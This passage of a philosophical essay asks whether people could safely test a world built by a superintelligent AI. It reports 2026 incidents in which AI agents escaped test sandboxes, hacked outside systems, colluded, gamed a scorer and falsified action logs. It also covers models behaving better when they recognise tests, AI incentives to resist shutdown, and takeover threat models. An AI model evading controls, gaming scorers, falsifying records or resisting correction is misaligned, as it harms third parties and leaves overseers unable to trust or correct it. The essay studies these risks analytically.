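Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no relation to people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). These findings may matter more for anyone inspecting a world than the size of the shift, because inspectors would depend on the AI's description for nearly everything they could not see.

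The fourth experiment involved real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Suppose inspectors' ratings of a new world follow a bell curve with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 20, and anyone whose rating is above 50 votes yes. About 40 per cent would approve. If a conversation raised every rating by 13 points, about 66 per cent would. The experiments show how a present-day AI could win such a vote when opinion is fairly evenly divided, but not that an AI could make people accept a world they found repulsive. The participants were also discussing ordinary policies for a few minutes, with no special reason to be on guard.

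The effect also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the invented vote, a remaining shift of 1.9 points would give only about 44 per cent approval. A last judge could therefore avoid the AI for several months before answering. But residents of a trial world might talk to it every day, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

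## Why a trial world built by a superintelligent AI is unsafe

The builder of a trial world will have a great deal of power over the people in it, even if nobody has rigged the world to win approval. The third step of the test-run argument is that people do not trust a superintelligent AI with that power, even for a trial. Whether they are right depends on how much power a trial requires, what could limit that power, and how much people could learn from a trial that seemed to go well.

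### What the builder would need

Suppose ten thousand volunteers, including the nurse, agree to spend five years in a world where nobody works or ages. The AI that builds and runs this world needs several kinds of power, and it could use each of them in other ways:

| What the trial requires | What else the AI could do with it |
|---|---|
| Medicine that stops ageing in every resident | Change residents' bodies or minds in ways no doctor could detect |
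| Machines that do all the work, including policing | Use force on residents, who would have nobody else to call |
| Its own energy supply and factories | Build things nobody asked for |
| Detailed knowledge of what each resident needs | Work out who will object, and when |
| Daily conversation with residents | Persuade them |
| Defences against outsiders who want the medicine | Keep out anyone who comes to end the trial |

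Many people fear that a superintelligent AI would seize powers like these, and the trial would give it those powers. Keeping the trial small does not help much. A trial of ten thousand people would include only about one in every 800,000 people alive, but an AI that can stop ageing in ten thousand bodies knows enough about human biology to threaten everyone else.

People would therefore have to trust the AI before the trial began, so using the trial to decide whether to trust it would be circular. They could still use it to find out whether they like the world if they had other grounds for trust, for example if scientists learned to read an AI's aims directly from its internal workings. But then they could ask the AI for an honest forecast instead, unless nothing could substitute for living through the years. The third step is strongest against people who hope that one trial will settle both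 questions.

People often grant power to find out whether somebody deserves it. A hospital, for example, lets a new surgeon start with minor operations under supervision. This works because the supervisors understand surgery at least as well as she does and can take over partway through an operation. People supervising a superintelligent AI would understand much less than it did, so they would have to rely on limits it could not get around.

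*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out an argument that such limits would fail by default, but takes no position on whether the conclusion is true. In its example, a robot's makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could promise somebody a reward for acting on its behalf, build a second robot that has no such orders, rub out the chalk, or do something its makers had not imagined. A fence around a trial world would be much stronger than a chalk line, but the AI could still act on the fence and talk to the people guarding it.

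### Agents that reached real systems

Nobody has tried to confine a superintelligent AI. But in 2026, developers discovered that much weaker AI agents (models that carry out long series of actions on a computer) had reached real systems during tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes a test of hacking ability that it ran in July. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

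OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found false entries, all small-scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined.

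OpenAI had checked the test environment beforehand. In late May, one of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these were, and testing resumed. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July.

After OpenAI's disclosure, the AI company Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. *Improving our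 alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

None of this shows that a superintelligent AI would betray the people in a trial world. The testers had asked the models to hack something and switched off many of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some refused to take part. Anthropic found no sign in its own cases that the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

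The cases are better evidence about the supervisors. Competent people missed or misread early signs in systems they had built themselves, and they struggled to reconstruct events afterwards. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. A five-year trial with ten thousand residents would produce 50,000 person-years of records, and inspectors would also have to rely on AI to go through them.

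OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the attack, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Some had no legitimate solution, and agents that could not do the task turned their attention to the scorer. Something similar could happen in a trial world, where the residents' verdict is the score. If the builder must win the approval of all ten thousand, and one of them is like Bykvist's bachelor, who wants whichever life he doesn't have, the builder can't succeed honestly, but it could succeed by changing the bachelor or falsifying his answer. The parallel is loose, but never asking a builder for unanimous approval would be a simple precaution.

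### Whether anyone could go back

A trial is reversible if somebody can end it, the residents can resume their old lives, and the rest of the world has not changed too much in the meantime. Each of these conditions could fail even if the other two held.

Almost any aim gives an AI a reason to keep a trial going, since it can do more for that aim while running things than after being switched off. Its makers would need to have built it to accept being stopped. Even then, residents who love their new life might defend it, and a government would find it hard to force thousands of contented people to start ageing again. If one resident in a hundred has a baby each year, the trial will also produce about 500 children who have never lived anywhere else.

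The nurse could leave the trial and still find that her old life was gone. People outside it might have copied the new medicine or the machines, and they would still know how to make them after the trial ended. If the AI had copied itself elsewhere, ending the trial would not stop it.

A worse return also lowers the risk worth taking. In the earlier example, a safe trial gave an even chance of finding a 10 or going home to a present life of 6, so it was worth 8 on average. If the nurse can go home only to a 4, the average falls to 7. With a failed trial again worth −1,000 and happening with probability *q*, she should enter only if

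7(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q* > 6,

which requires *q* to be below about one in 1,000. With a full return, she could have accepted about one in 500. If she could return only to a life worth 2 or less, even a perfectly safe trial would give her no reason to go.

### What a small or short trial leaves out

Suppose that a world run by a superintelligent AI has a 1 per cent chance each year of collapsing into tyranny. A five-year trial would then have about a 95 per cent chance (0.99⁵) of passing without a collapse, but the world would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of lasting 300 years. So the trial would probably look safe even though the world would probably collapse within its residents' promised 300-year lifetimes.

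The ten thousand residents would also be unusual because they would not age while eight billion other people still did. Some of their pleasure might come from being so lucky, and nobody would have that advantage if everyone stopped ageing. The trial could also rely on the old world for things that are easy to overlook, such as new music, visitors, or courts that settle disputes between the AI and a resident.

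A five-year trial is too short to hear from people who grew up in the trial world, because even the oldest children born there would be under five when it ended. A trial would have to last about twenty years to question adults who were born there, and about forty to learn how they raised their own children. A world without ageing might have very few children, so there might be too few people born there to learn much from.

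Perhaps the biggest difference between a trial and the permanent world is that people could leave only the trial, so a trial doesn't test how the AI would treat people who can't leave. An AI that needs its residents to stay has a reason to treat them well, and it loses that reason when the old world closes. Residents can also speak more freely when they have somewhere to go afterwards.

People could make the trial larger, longer and more independent of the outside. Each change would make it more like the permanent world but also harder to undo, and a trial that included everyone and had no end date would be the permanent world.

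### Good behaviour while people can still say no

An AI that wanted to win approval for a permanent world would have a reason to behave well during the trial. How much its good behaviour proves depends largely on whether it can tell the two apart. Suppose people think that an AI is as likely as not to be trustworthy. A trustworthy AI always behaves well in a trial. An untrustworthy one behaves well 10 per cent of the time if it can't tell that people are testing it, and 99 per cent of the time if it can. The probability that the AI is trustworthy then changes as follows:

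| If an untrustworthy AI | After one good trial | After three good trials |
|---|---|---|
| can't recognise a trial | 91% | 99.9% |
| can recognise a trial | 50.3% | 50.8% |

In the second row, even fifteen years of good behaviour barely changes the probability. Hiding the trial from the AI would probably not help. People can end a trial but not a permanent world, so an untrustworthy AI only needs to work out whether they can still end this one. It could behave well for as long as they had that power, whatever they had told it.

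Current models can often recognise a test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they knew they were being tested. Anthropic expects auditing to get harder as models improve, partly because they may behave better when they recognise a test. In its view, building tests that reliably reveal every failure before release is an unsolved problem.

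In Anthropic's incidents, models also excused harmful actions on the grounds that nothing around them was real. In July, Anthropic thought its models had arguably been reasonable to take real systems for part of the exercise, but by September it had changed its mind about the most serious case, which involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. The model had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet but kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise the evidence as real when they saw it piece by piece, without the earlier history. When the researchers replayed the events with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

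Another model correctly identified its target as real and stopped. When the researchers replayed the same moment repeatedly, the model usually carried on. The first run alone would have been reassuring, and nobody could have known from it that stopping was unusual.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the test and ran Mythos 5 in it 150 times. The model did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of the runs, always after treating at least part of the situation as fake. In about a quarter of these harmful runs, it treated the computer systems as real but the people it met as bots or actors. Anthropic advises caution about these figures because the situation really was simulated and another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

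A builder that reasoned like this would be dangerous in a trial world. It might know that the trial was a test, conclude that the residents were part of it, and therefore take their suffering less seriously. So bad conduct in a trial might not predict bad conduct afterwards either, but the residents would already have suffered from it.

### Whether the first real try must succeed

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people have to succeed on the first real try at making a superintelligent AI safe. People can practise on weaker systems because they survive the mistakes. But those systems can't kill everyone, so methods that work on them may still fail on the first system that can. If they do, nobody will be left to improve them.

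Critics expect developers to release slightly stronger systems one after another and correct the faults they find at each step. On this view there is no single first try, because every system closely resembles the one before it. A superintelligent AI would arrive after many rounds of correction, and older AI systems that people already understood could help supervise it.

The events of 2026 offer evidence for both sides. In Anthropic's simulated tests, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31 and 33 per cent of runs respectively, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. In another set of tests, which models could not complete without trying to leave a confined environment, Mythos 5 tried to leave 59 per cent of the time, Opus 5 tried 15 per cent of the time and Mythos 5.1 never did. OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and added monitoring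 that alerts staff when agents do something dangerous. Both companies found faults, survived them and made changes, as the critics expect.

But the corrections came after the models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had also tried a version of Mythos 5 with extra training exercises in respecting boundaries, but chose the version without them, partly because its employees found it much more usable. It now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake. So a developer can have a correction available and still not make it, for reasons that seem sensible at the time.

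Step-by-step correction also needs time between the steps. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November 2026 that test scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. About eight weeks passed between the first signs that OpenAI's staff noticed and the discovery of what its agents had done to Hugging Face. At the faster rate, models would improve as much in eight weeks as they used to in about fifteen. In Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get.

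Both sides can accept that developing AI gradually, and learning from each failure, may still lead to a system whose failure nobody would survive, but may also make that failure much less likely. They disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones. Those lessons would apply well if stronger systems fail in the same ways as weaker ones, only more often or with worse results, but badly if an AI starts to hide its aims only once it is strong enough to benefit from hiding them, because the weaker systems would have given people no practice with that failure.

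Even someone who accepts the critics' view, and so believes in correction at each step, would want many smaller steps before a trial world. The test runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A five-year trial would last more than a thousand times as long as the longest of them, and it would put the AI in charge of a society instead of giving it a hacking exercise.

### When testing for safety is itself unsafe

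It might seem that people could find out how risky trials are by running some. Suppose the nurse wants to be 95 per cent confident that the probability of disaster is below one in 500. If no trial has failed, she needs *n* successful trials, where

(1 − 1/500)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives an *n* of about 1,500. But if the real risk were exactly one in 500, the chance of at least one disaster during those 1,500 trials would be 95 per cent. The evidence that would reassure her is therefore very dangerous to collect. One disaster might also be the end of the experiment, since a failure of this kind could affect people far outside the trial.

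Kovarik and colleagues describe this difficulty for a related hypothesis, that almost any goal leads to human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme. They remain neutral on whether the hypothesis is true, but they argue that nobody should test it by experiment without already being confident that it is false. Even gathering indirect evidence usually requires building a powerful AI, so they ask whether people could examine the arguments for the hypothesis with theoretical models instead.

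A useful model can be inaccurate, but it can't omit whatever the argument is about. If someone claims that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't show whether he is right. The argument about extinction is more demanding, and Kovarik and colleagues list what a model would need in order to examine it:

- Things people care about, such as happiness, can't be basic quantities that the AI simply reads off and increases.
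- The AI can modify or take apart almost anything in the environment.
- The extinction of humanity is a possible outcome.
- The AI has at least one way around restrictions, for example because it can copy itself, use other agents, alter whatever enforces the restrictions, or exploit something its designer did not know about.

The real world meets all these conditions, but nobody can work out mathematically what an AI's best strategy there would be. Simpler worlds that people can analyse tend to leave out one of the conditions. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that current scientific methods might therefore be unable to detect the risk, even if it is real.

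If the trial world is a small, closely guarded village with few resources, the AI may behave well because it has nothing to gain by seizing power, or no way to do it. People would learn more from a trial in which the AI could take over and chose not to, but that trial would expose them to the risk they wanted to measure.

Kovarik and colleagues also acknowledge that people might split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. Developers could test separately whether an AI admits its mistakes, gives up on an impossible task, or accepts an order to stop. These tests are useful, and some would catch the kinds of behaviour that appeared in 2026. But an AI that passed them all might still behave differently if it faced every temptation at once, for years, with a whole society depending on it.

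### Changing the builder or the place

Some people would try to make a trial safer. They could give the work to a weaker AI, build the world inside a computer, or leave the AI out. Each change removes some of the power that makes a trial dangerous, and with it some of what people wanted to try.

People might build the trial world with a weaker AI, one that is better than humans at designing houses or running clinics but no better at strategy or persuasion, so that it could not take over even if it tried. They could watch it and stop it, as they do with present-day systems. But it probably could not end ageing or replace all human work, so the nurse would be judging a more comfortable version of her present world. She would still learn something about how she takes to leisure, and each later trial could go a little further.

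A trial would also need many copies of the weaker AI, and copies that are harmless individually may be harmful as a group. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Letting a superintelligent AI draw up the plans and a weaker one carry them out would bring back much of the original danger, because people would be building something they did not understand, and the superintelligent AI could have chosen it as a siren world.

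Volunteers could enter a simulated world and leave by taking off a headset. They would keep their homes and bodies, so going back would be much easier. But five years of experience would still take about five years, and their bodies would keep ageing. They would also know that the new world was not real, and that alone might change whether people who care about reality wanted it. If the organisers hid this, the volunteers could not give proper consent to the trial.

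Somebody would also have to decide how the simulated world works. People can program a pleasant town, but they don't know what a society looks like after two centuries without ageing. If they ask a superintelligent AI to fill in the details, they are again relying on its honesty, with no independent way to check whether the real world would turn out like the simulated one. Replacing the volunteers with simulated people would remove the time limit, but those people might matter morally as much as anyone else. Either way, the computer running the world would need better isolation than the test environments of 2026 had.

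**A human-run trial.** A community could agree to live without paid jobs for five years, with human organisers, a fixed budget and the country's ordinary laws. Residents could go home, journalists could visit, and the police could arrest an organiser who abused his position. This is by far the safest of the three because the organisers would be no more capable than the people supervising them. However, it would leave out nearly everything that only a superintelligent AI could provide, including life without ageing and abundance without work. Residents could describe living without a job, but they would have no experience of depending on an AI that nobody can overrule.

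## What could be done without a trial

A safe trial would have to leave out most of what a superintelligent AI might do, and a complete trial would put the AI in charge. Without a trial, people could still settle a few requirements in advance, ask the AI to keep their options open, postpone the decision, leave it to AIs that reason well about morality, or change the world in small steps.

### Settling the basics first

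The conclusion of the test-run argument is that people should work out some basics of what they want before they ask an AI for the rest. Likely candidates are the rules that anyone may leave a new world, that nobody may make a change people can't undo, and that nobody may alter people's minds to make them like the result.

People can know this much even if they can't judge a finished world in advance, because they have already experienced what the basics would prevent. The nurse has never lived without ageing, but she has been stuck in a bad job and people have lied to her. She can be fairly sure she would hate being unable to leave a world she disliked, whatever else it was like.

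Another reason for wanting a future doesn't depend on having experienced it. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and a free choice of occupation. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill looks for similar goods for a whole society. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would also keep a wide variety of futures possible and help people reflect on their values. A teenager with no idea what she wants to do in life can still know that a good education will keep her options open.

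The basics are hard to apply. A ban on irreversible change seems to count both for and against an anti-ageing medicine. About 60 million people die every year, and the medicine would prevent many of those irreversible deaths, but it might also change society permanently. Freedom to leave is at odds with a low risk of catastrophe if the people who leave know how to make a terrible weapon. In such cases, people would have to decide which basic matters more, and to decide well they might need to know what the resulting worlds would be like.

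Future people may also come to reject the basics. A reader commenting on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) suggests tying the future to the values people hold in 2026, but concedes that past civilisations would have used the same rule to preserve the obedience of wives. Rules about how people make decisions are safer in this respect than rules about how they should live, because they leave people able to correct their mistakes. But if people can change the basics, an AI can try to persuade them to. One defence would be to require two votes several years apart, since the effect of the AI's persuasion may fade in between.

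### An AI that keeps options open

Defenders of the simpler view can fall back on the claim that an AI that can't tell which world people want would at least keep its changes reversible and let people go on reflecting.

This takes much less knowledge of people's preferences than designing a world for them. Suppose the nurse will live another 300 years and the AI can give her one of two permanent worlds. One would be a 10 for her and the other a 0, and the AI is 90 per cent sure which is which. If it acts at once, her expected score is 9. If it leaves her in her present life, a 6, for ten years, and she then knows which world suits her, her average score is

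(10 × 6 + 290 × 10) / 300 ≈ 9.87.

The AI should act at once only if it is more than 98.7 per cent sure. It can work out that it should wait even if it doesn't know which world she wants.

The AI does have to know what she would lose by waiting. If she had only 35 years left, ten years of reflection would lower her average to about 8.86, so acting at once would be slightly better. The calculation also assumes that she can find the answer during those ten years. If she could learn it only by living in one of the two worlds, she might be just as unsure at the end, and the AI would have made her wait ten years for nothing.

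The AI also has to give more weight to options that people might come to care about, including for reasons they haven't thought of yet. If it only counted options, it could close the last hospital ward and register almost no loss, because people could still furnish their homes in a million different ways. A rough list of everything people have ever valued would help a lot, and making one is far easier than ranking all possible worlds.

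The fallback does less to reduce how much people must trust the AI. An AI that did nothing would need little trust, but it would not protect anyone's options, because other people would go on changing the world and might build a second AI. To keep options open for everyone, the AI would have to stop anyone who tried to close them, and that could take as much power as running a trial world. It would also have to judge accurately how little it knew. If the AI put its confidence at 99 per cent when only 90 per cent was justified, it would act at once, and people would discover the error too late. People also could not easily tell whether the ways of going back would work until they tried one.

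### Postponing the decision

People could instead put off building a superintelligent AI until they know more about what they want. Toby Ord, another philosopher, sets out such a plan in *The Precipice* (2020), and *What is existential security* quotes its three phases. Humanity first reaches a state in which the risk of a catastrophe it could never recover from is low and stays low. People then work out, in a long reflection, what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards create it. A bibliographical note on Hanson's *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021) collects proposals for how long the reflection should last, which range from centuries to millions of years.

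Ord defended the plan in a reply to Dai. He argues that people have made great moral progress in the last three thousand years, even though few were free to think about moral questions and those few were often out of touch with one another. He thinks people should be able to answer these questions if they remove the traps they could get stuck in and keep thinking for long enough, ideally thousands of years. In the meantime, he would have them delay only radical steps, such as building a superintelligent AI or spreading through the galaxy, until they had found a low-risk way to take them or knew that the risk was unavoidable.

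Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, would accept a much shorter reflection if it was enough, and thinks simulated people or aligned AIs could do much of the thinking quickly. He expects that a small group may have to use a powerful AI to stop everyone else from destroying the world with theirs. In his view, the group should then leave the question of what future to build to some healthy process that allows for moral growth. To show why moral growth matters, he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals for all time.

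A commenter objected that no process is neutral, because whoever chooses one uses their own values to do it, and those values still influence the result. Defenders replied that people who reflect will probably agree on large questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and can each decide for themselves on questions like which ice cream to eat. The nurse's question seems to fall between these two kinds. She could choose to grow old even if her neighbours did not, but she could have a world in which everyone grew old together only if the others agreed.

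Reflection is also difficult while people are competing, since anyone who stops to think may lose out to someone who doesn't. One remedy is to let AIs do the competing. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals, and each has an aligned AI that earns money and provides protection. Alice and Bob can then take their time deciding what they want, and their AIs can later use what they have gained to bring it about. But reflection and competition are hard to separate. Alice will think better if she talks to Bob, but talking also gives him a chance to manipulate her. They may also miss the best time to make a fair bargain. Both would gladly promise to respect each other while neither knows who will end up stronger, but if one is far ahead by the time they finish thinking, that person will find the promise less attractive.

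MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea he calls viatopia, a stage at which people don't yet know what the best future is but are well placed to reach one close to it. He argues against aiming at one ideal society, because people in every generation have been confident of their ideal and their descendants have found its mistakes obvious. Solving the most urgent problems one at a time is safer, but it does little to help people set priorities when many huge problems arrive together. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he compares viatopia to the American constitutional convention, which set up a way of making decisions and left most of the decisions to later generations. He also wants many people to share power during this period. A single ruler would probably reflect badly even if he tried, since people tend to improve their values by arguing with their equals.

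### What waiting costs

By one measure, humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting. Some galaxies pass beyond its reach every year because the universe is expanding, but Ord puts the relative loss at about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a million years of reflection would reduce what people could ever reach by about 0.02 per cent.

People alive today would lose far more. The nurse is fifty, so she would be dead for most of even a single century of reflection. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He finds that, from the point of view of existing people, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

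A simplified version of the sum shows why. Take someone with 40 years left who could expect 1,400 if the AI turned out well, and let *p* be the probability that it kills everyone. She gains years on average if

1,400(1 − *p*) > 40,

so she should accept any *p* below about 97 per cent. But the sum comes out the same if *p* is the share of people who would certainly die. It then recommends killing 97 people in every hundred today so that the other three can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to that, so the expected number of years can't be all that matters. The simple sum also takes for granted that 1,400 years would be 35 times as good for the nurse as 40, which is just the kind of thing the test-run argument says she can't know.

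Bostrom is more careful than this in his own models, which allow for differences in the quality of life and for extra years being worth less and less. In the version he posted for discussion, he stresses that he has left out other important factors, including how to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best course under many of the assumptions he tried is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. A brief pause might be long enough to fix a fault in the AI, but hardly long enough to find out what people want from the next few centuries.

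### Reflection that goes wrong

Waiting helps only if people use the time well, and Dai doubts that they would. He thinks humans are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad. They care a lot about status, and flattery or a plausible argument can easily mislead them. People this flawed could not safely direct a powerful AI even if it obeyed them perfectly. He prefers the name "long self-correction" because "reflection" suggests that people mainly need more time to think. He hopes the slow and rather mysterious progress of the past will continue if nobody gains the power to disrupt it, but he accepts that it may fail.

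Ord largely agrees with Dai about the flaws but would make humanity safe before taking time to think. Dai replies that humanity won't be safe until the flaws are nearly corrected, because people could at any stage end the process out of overconfidence or drift into values they never escape. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them. Guesses at how much of the future's value will be lost to bad deliberation range from about a fifth to well over half, and nobody has a good way to narrow that range.

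The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would itself be a trap. In the excerpts collected in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he points out that many small local choices often push in the same direction and can add up, within a few decades, to a change that is extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take something like a world government. People would also get used to a static world of discussion and might come to think it ideal. If a small group could veto any proposal to end the reflection, it might go on forever.

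Ord says he would delay only radical steps, which answers the objection to a total ban but doesn't deal with small choices. If those go unrestricted, society will have changed beyond recognition long before the reflection ends, and the people who finally decide may have little in common with those who postponed the decision.

### Handing the choice to AIs

If people are such poor judges, they might do better to let someone else decide. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, then a visiting scholar at Forethought, proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think hard about morality and revise their values as they learn. The case for a handover is that AIs could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and quick enough to manage a period of very rapid change.

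By the essay's rough guesses, a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and a future that nobody steered by moral values would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. Bentham's Bulldog expects the unsteered future if humans stay in control, which on these guesses would lose more than 99 per cent of what the future could be worth. Most of the loss concerns digital minds, which could greatly outnumber humans and which humans might neglect, much as they now neglect the suffering of wild animals.

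People should hand over power only when they have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. The AIs should also be good at philosophy, willing to change their values for good reasons, stable in what they want, and intelligent enough for the decisions they take over. Before the handover, they should prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and advise humans who still make the large decisions. If the handover comes early, people should ideally have a legal way to take power back.

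Bentham's Bulldog would not keep a human veto after that, arguing that letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his chess. But Carlsen and the beginner agree on what counts as winning, whereas the nurse and an AI may disagree about what would make her life go well, and part of the answer may depend on what she comes to care about. Bentham's Bulldog replies in the essay that if there are moral facts, people ought to care about them, and if there are none, the AIs should work out a compromise between the values people would hold after ideal reflection. That compromise faces the earlier difficulty that the same person might reach different values by different routes.

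In one version of the proposal, humans keep the solar system and a large share of resources, and the AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. This would make a handover easier to accept, but it does almost nothing to solve the test-run problem. The nurse would live in the human part, where somebody would still have to decide whether people should work or grow old.

The conditions would also be hard to check. The essay suggests two kinds of evidence against scheming. The first is consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where the AIs could misbehave, but a scheming AI would behave the same way until nobody could stop it. The second, reading an AI's motives from its internal workings, would be better evidence if scientists learned to do it reliably. A legal right to take power back would fail if the AIs refused to honour it, which is when people would need it most.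 Bentham's Bulldog fairly replies that humans have also kept harmful institutions going for very long periods, so leaving power with them is not obviously safer. Still, people could wait a decade and then hand over power, but they might not be able to take it back once they had.

### Experiments in living

If people can learn whether they want a new life only by living it, long reflection may give them only well-argued guesses, even if they reason well and debate for a thousand years. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* imagines a student who is sure she wants to be a doctor because her parents would be proud. After more than ten years of training, she starts work and finds she hates it. The commenter recommends that society take small steps, see what happens and then discuss what to do next.

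Mill had recommended something similar in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that people should be free to try "experiments of living", as long as they did not harm others, because nobody knows enough to say which way of life is best. In a 1991 article, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reads Mill's life as such an experiment. His father had brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good. In 1826, when he was twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once, and realised that he would not. He fell into a long depression and recovered partly by reading poetry. On Anderson's reading, Bentham's theory could not explain the breakdown or the recovery, so Mill had evidence against it and changed his view of what makes a life good.

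Mill's question was a small test run in the imagination. It gave him a true answer about himself without anyone building the reformed world, although he needed years of living by the theory before he thought to ask it. The experiment also did little harm, since it disrupted one life and he could change course.

Robert Nozick extended the idea to whole communities in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much for any single society to be best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which anyone may found a community on any principles, as long as people join by choice and can leave. Communities that nobody wants to live in would empty, and others would copy the ones that thrive. People would find out what suits them by moving, so nobody would have to design the best society in advance. In a forum comment on viatopia, Charbel Raphael likewise suggests small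 and medium-sized "mini-topias" alongside a shared long-term aim.

The Amish of North America are one example of such evidence. They live in close religious communities that restrict cars, mains electricity and much other technology. Children usually leave school at about fourteen, and many have more freedom from about sixteen. They decide for themselves, usually by their early twenties, whether to be baptised into the church. Researchers generally estimate that 85 per cent or more of them join.

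That is a high figure for a demanding way of life, but their upbringing explains a good deal of it. People who leave have eight years of schooling and may have few friends outside, and their families may shun them if they leave after baptism. In 1972, when the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling early, Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children what they wanted. Nozick also recognised the problem and thought children would somehow have to learn about the other communities open to them. Very few outsiders join the Amish, so most people, Amish or not, prefer the life they grew up with.

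Selection also affects retention, because the parents of each generation are people who stayed. Suppose half the children in a community are content by nature and have a 5 per cent chance of leaving, while the other half are restless and have a 25 per cent chance. Overall, 15 per cent leave. If all children take after their parents, and both kinds have equally large families, only about 10 per cent will leave five generations later. Retention will have risen from 85 to about 90 per cent without any improvement in life there.

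The Amish are probably better evidence about how to choose a way of life than about which one is best. They consider what a new technology would do to their community before they accept it, and they sometimes reverse their decisions. Around 1910, church leaders in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, told members to remove the telephones some had installed at home. They later allowed shared telephones in outdoor sheds. They could do this because the rest of the world carried on around them and a telephone can't prevent its own removal. Nozick's framework would be harder to apply to superintelligent AI, since a community that built one could put every other community at risk. Some authority would have to prevent that and protect the right to leave, and people can't test such an authority in one small village.

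### Where approved steps can lead

Even if people approve every step, they may end up somewhere they would never have chosen. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose three groups of equal size vote on three changes, each of which helps two groups a little and hurts the third more:

| | Nurses | Farmers | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Second change | +1 | −3 | +1 |
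| Third change | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every change wins by two votes to one, and at the end all three groups are worse off than when they started. They could avoid this by voting on the three changes as a package, but only if they knew beforehand what the later changes would be. Requiring everyone's consent would also prevent this, but it would block many good changes.

When people's values change along the way, they may not notice a loss. Suppose the nurse always wants a world one step beyond the one she is used to, and scores any world at 10 minus its distance in steps from the one she wants. She gives her present world a 9 and the next one a 10, so she takes the step. Once she is used to the new world, she gives it a 9 and wants to go one step further. After eight steps she still gives her world a 9, but before the first step she would have given it a 3.

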